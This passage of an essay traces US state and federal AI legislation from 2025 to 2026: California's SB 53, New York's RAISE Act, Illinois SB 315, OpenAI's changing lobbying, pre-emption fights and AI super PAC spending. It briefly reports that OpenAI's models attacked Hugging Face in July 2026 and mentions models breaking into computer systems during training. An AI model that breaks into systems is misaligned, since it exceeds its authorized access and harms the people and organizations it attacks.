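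Members of Congress were much less involved with SB 53. Two of the nine House Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, had retired. Lima-Strong recalled Pelosi's opposition to the earlier bill but reported no member of Congress opposing its successor. Members may have accepted the weaker bill, or perhaps nobody asked them to intervene.

### New York and Illinois

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and the Legislature passed it in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, that version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

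New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. SB 1047 had the same deadline, and New York adopted it three months after California chose 15 days.

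The RAISE Act did not require audits, and in July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce used this to argue for removing them from SB 53. Illinois did require audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reported that the legislature had passed the bill with broad support. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described it as modelled on the California and New York laws and quoted Pritzker's complaint that many in Washington were "captive to special interests".

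Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Wiener had twice failed to get such a requirement into law. Pritzker signed SB 315 three days before OpenAI's models began their attack on Hugging Face, so the attack could not have prompted Illinois to adopt it.

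OpenAI welcomed all three state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that they were moving the country towards a common baseline, a process he called "reverse federalism". In his letter to Newsom eleven months earlier, he had warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies competing with China. Similar laws in several states reduce that problem, so OpenAI could support them while still wanting one national standard. It no longer treated state action as an obstacle to that standard.

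### OpenAI asks for more

OpenAI went further on 21 August 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, by asking California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to include stricter cybersecurity rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year before.

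The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The company had since spent heavily on tighter controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could form a "moat" around established developers but might also be necessary. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 had undermined this regulatory capture theory in 2024, but the theory fits the company's position in 2026 much better.

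On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out covered audits after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described the pair as a framework for outside assessment. The bills regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one, so California still lacked the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required.

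The Business Software Alliance, a major trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California should not create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. Lehane, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also backed two other California bills and called for "mandatory, capability-based" federal rules. The large developers and their industry's lobbyists had mostly opposed SB 1047 together, but by September 2026 OpenAI was publicly supporting bills that the Alliance opposed.

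### The contest over pre-emption

Opponents of state AI laws could also win by persuading the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Republican leaders had spent weeks trying to save it, and some senators who had favoured it, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the companies that wanted the moratorium had lost. Wiener told the hearing two weeks later that "industry actors" had helped to push the proposal, and that its failure made it even more important for California to act.

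On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned.

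In 2026, supporters of pre-empting state AI laws began to offer federal rules in exchange. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft on 4 June. It would have paused state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan is a Democrat, but other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

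By September Senate negotiators were discussing something closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block a model goes beyond anything in SB 53, and Wiener's original bill had left the first decision about release to the developer. At least in the drafts, pre-emption therefore came with much stricter federal rules than it had fifteen months earlier. But in late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

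The 2024 positions are only a rough guide to this contest. As expected, Andreessen Horowitz and Obernolte wanted federal law to replace state law. But Lofgren and Eshoo had also argued in 2024 that AI was a proper subject for national rules, and two years later House Democrats rejected a bill that would have acted on that argument. The Democrats may have disliked the bill's terms, or trusted the Trump administration less than they had trusted Biden's.

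### The money on each side

Both sides also began to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Ron Conway, the investor who had lobbied against SB 1047, was another early backer.

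Public First, the rival network, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. The donors closely match the 2024 sides, although OpenAI was asking California for stricter rules in the same summer that its president, Brockman, was using his own money to help pay for a campaign against state regulation. He evidently had not changed his position when the company changed its own.

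The largest fight was over Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Using federal records, Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

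Bores came second, even though Public First, which supported AI regulation, had outspent its rival by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was poor evidence that voters had rejected the AI law Bores sponsored. But the race showed politicians that sponsoring such a law could attract millions of dollars in attacks.

Leading the Future became more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. In the most expensive contested race, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina.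 She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans mattered more than AI policy. Public First therefore overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats are equally uninformative, since those candidates would probably have won anyway. Sam Altman's judgement in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working is better supported, because Leading the Future had spent about $80 million and achieved little except Bores's defeat.

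### Wiener goes to Congress

Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in San Francisco when she retired. Pelosi endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Torrez and Seldon's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (2026) reported that Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, the day after the election. Wiener was due to take the seat in January.

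Pelosi's endorsement of Chan in 2026 is weak evidence that she had opposed SB 1047 to weaken a rival, since she could have preferred Chan for many other reasons. Wiener had been prominent in San Francisco for more than a decade and was best known for his work on housing, so his win is not good evidence of how voters felt about AI safety. But it shows that a politician could write the bill the industry had fought hardest, see it fail, try again, and still win the district where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

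### A delay, and for liability a defeat

The veto delayed California's requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections by a year. SB 1047's supporters won these in SB 53 mainly because they asked for less. Wiener gave up liability before he added the safety rules to the new bill, and gave up audits three weeks before Newsom signed it. The supporters would not have needed these concessions if they had become strong enough to overcome the governor's objections. The expert group and Anthropic's endorsement helped, but Newsom's own staff had already worked on the bill.

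Narrower demands explain 2026 less well. Illinois enacted the annual audits that California had dropped, OpenAI asked for tougher rules than it had recently opposed, and Newsom's office recommended mandatory safety standards. By then the supporters had gained strength, partly by organising in more states and partly through events they had not caused. Unions had also found that they could win on AI on their own. At the end of September Newsom signed a group of laws protecting workers and promoted them as the first of their kind in the country (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

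Liability is the exception, as neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer pay damages for failing to take reasonable care against a catastrophe. Large companies had more reason to fear that part of SB 1047 than any other, and OpenAI left it out of the list of changes it wanted in August 2026. The Senate draft came closest to reviving it by including a duty of care, but the draft also contained the pre-emption that Wiener had spent two years resisting.
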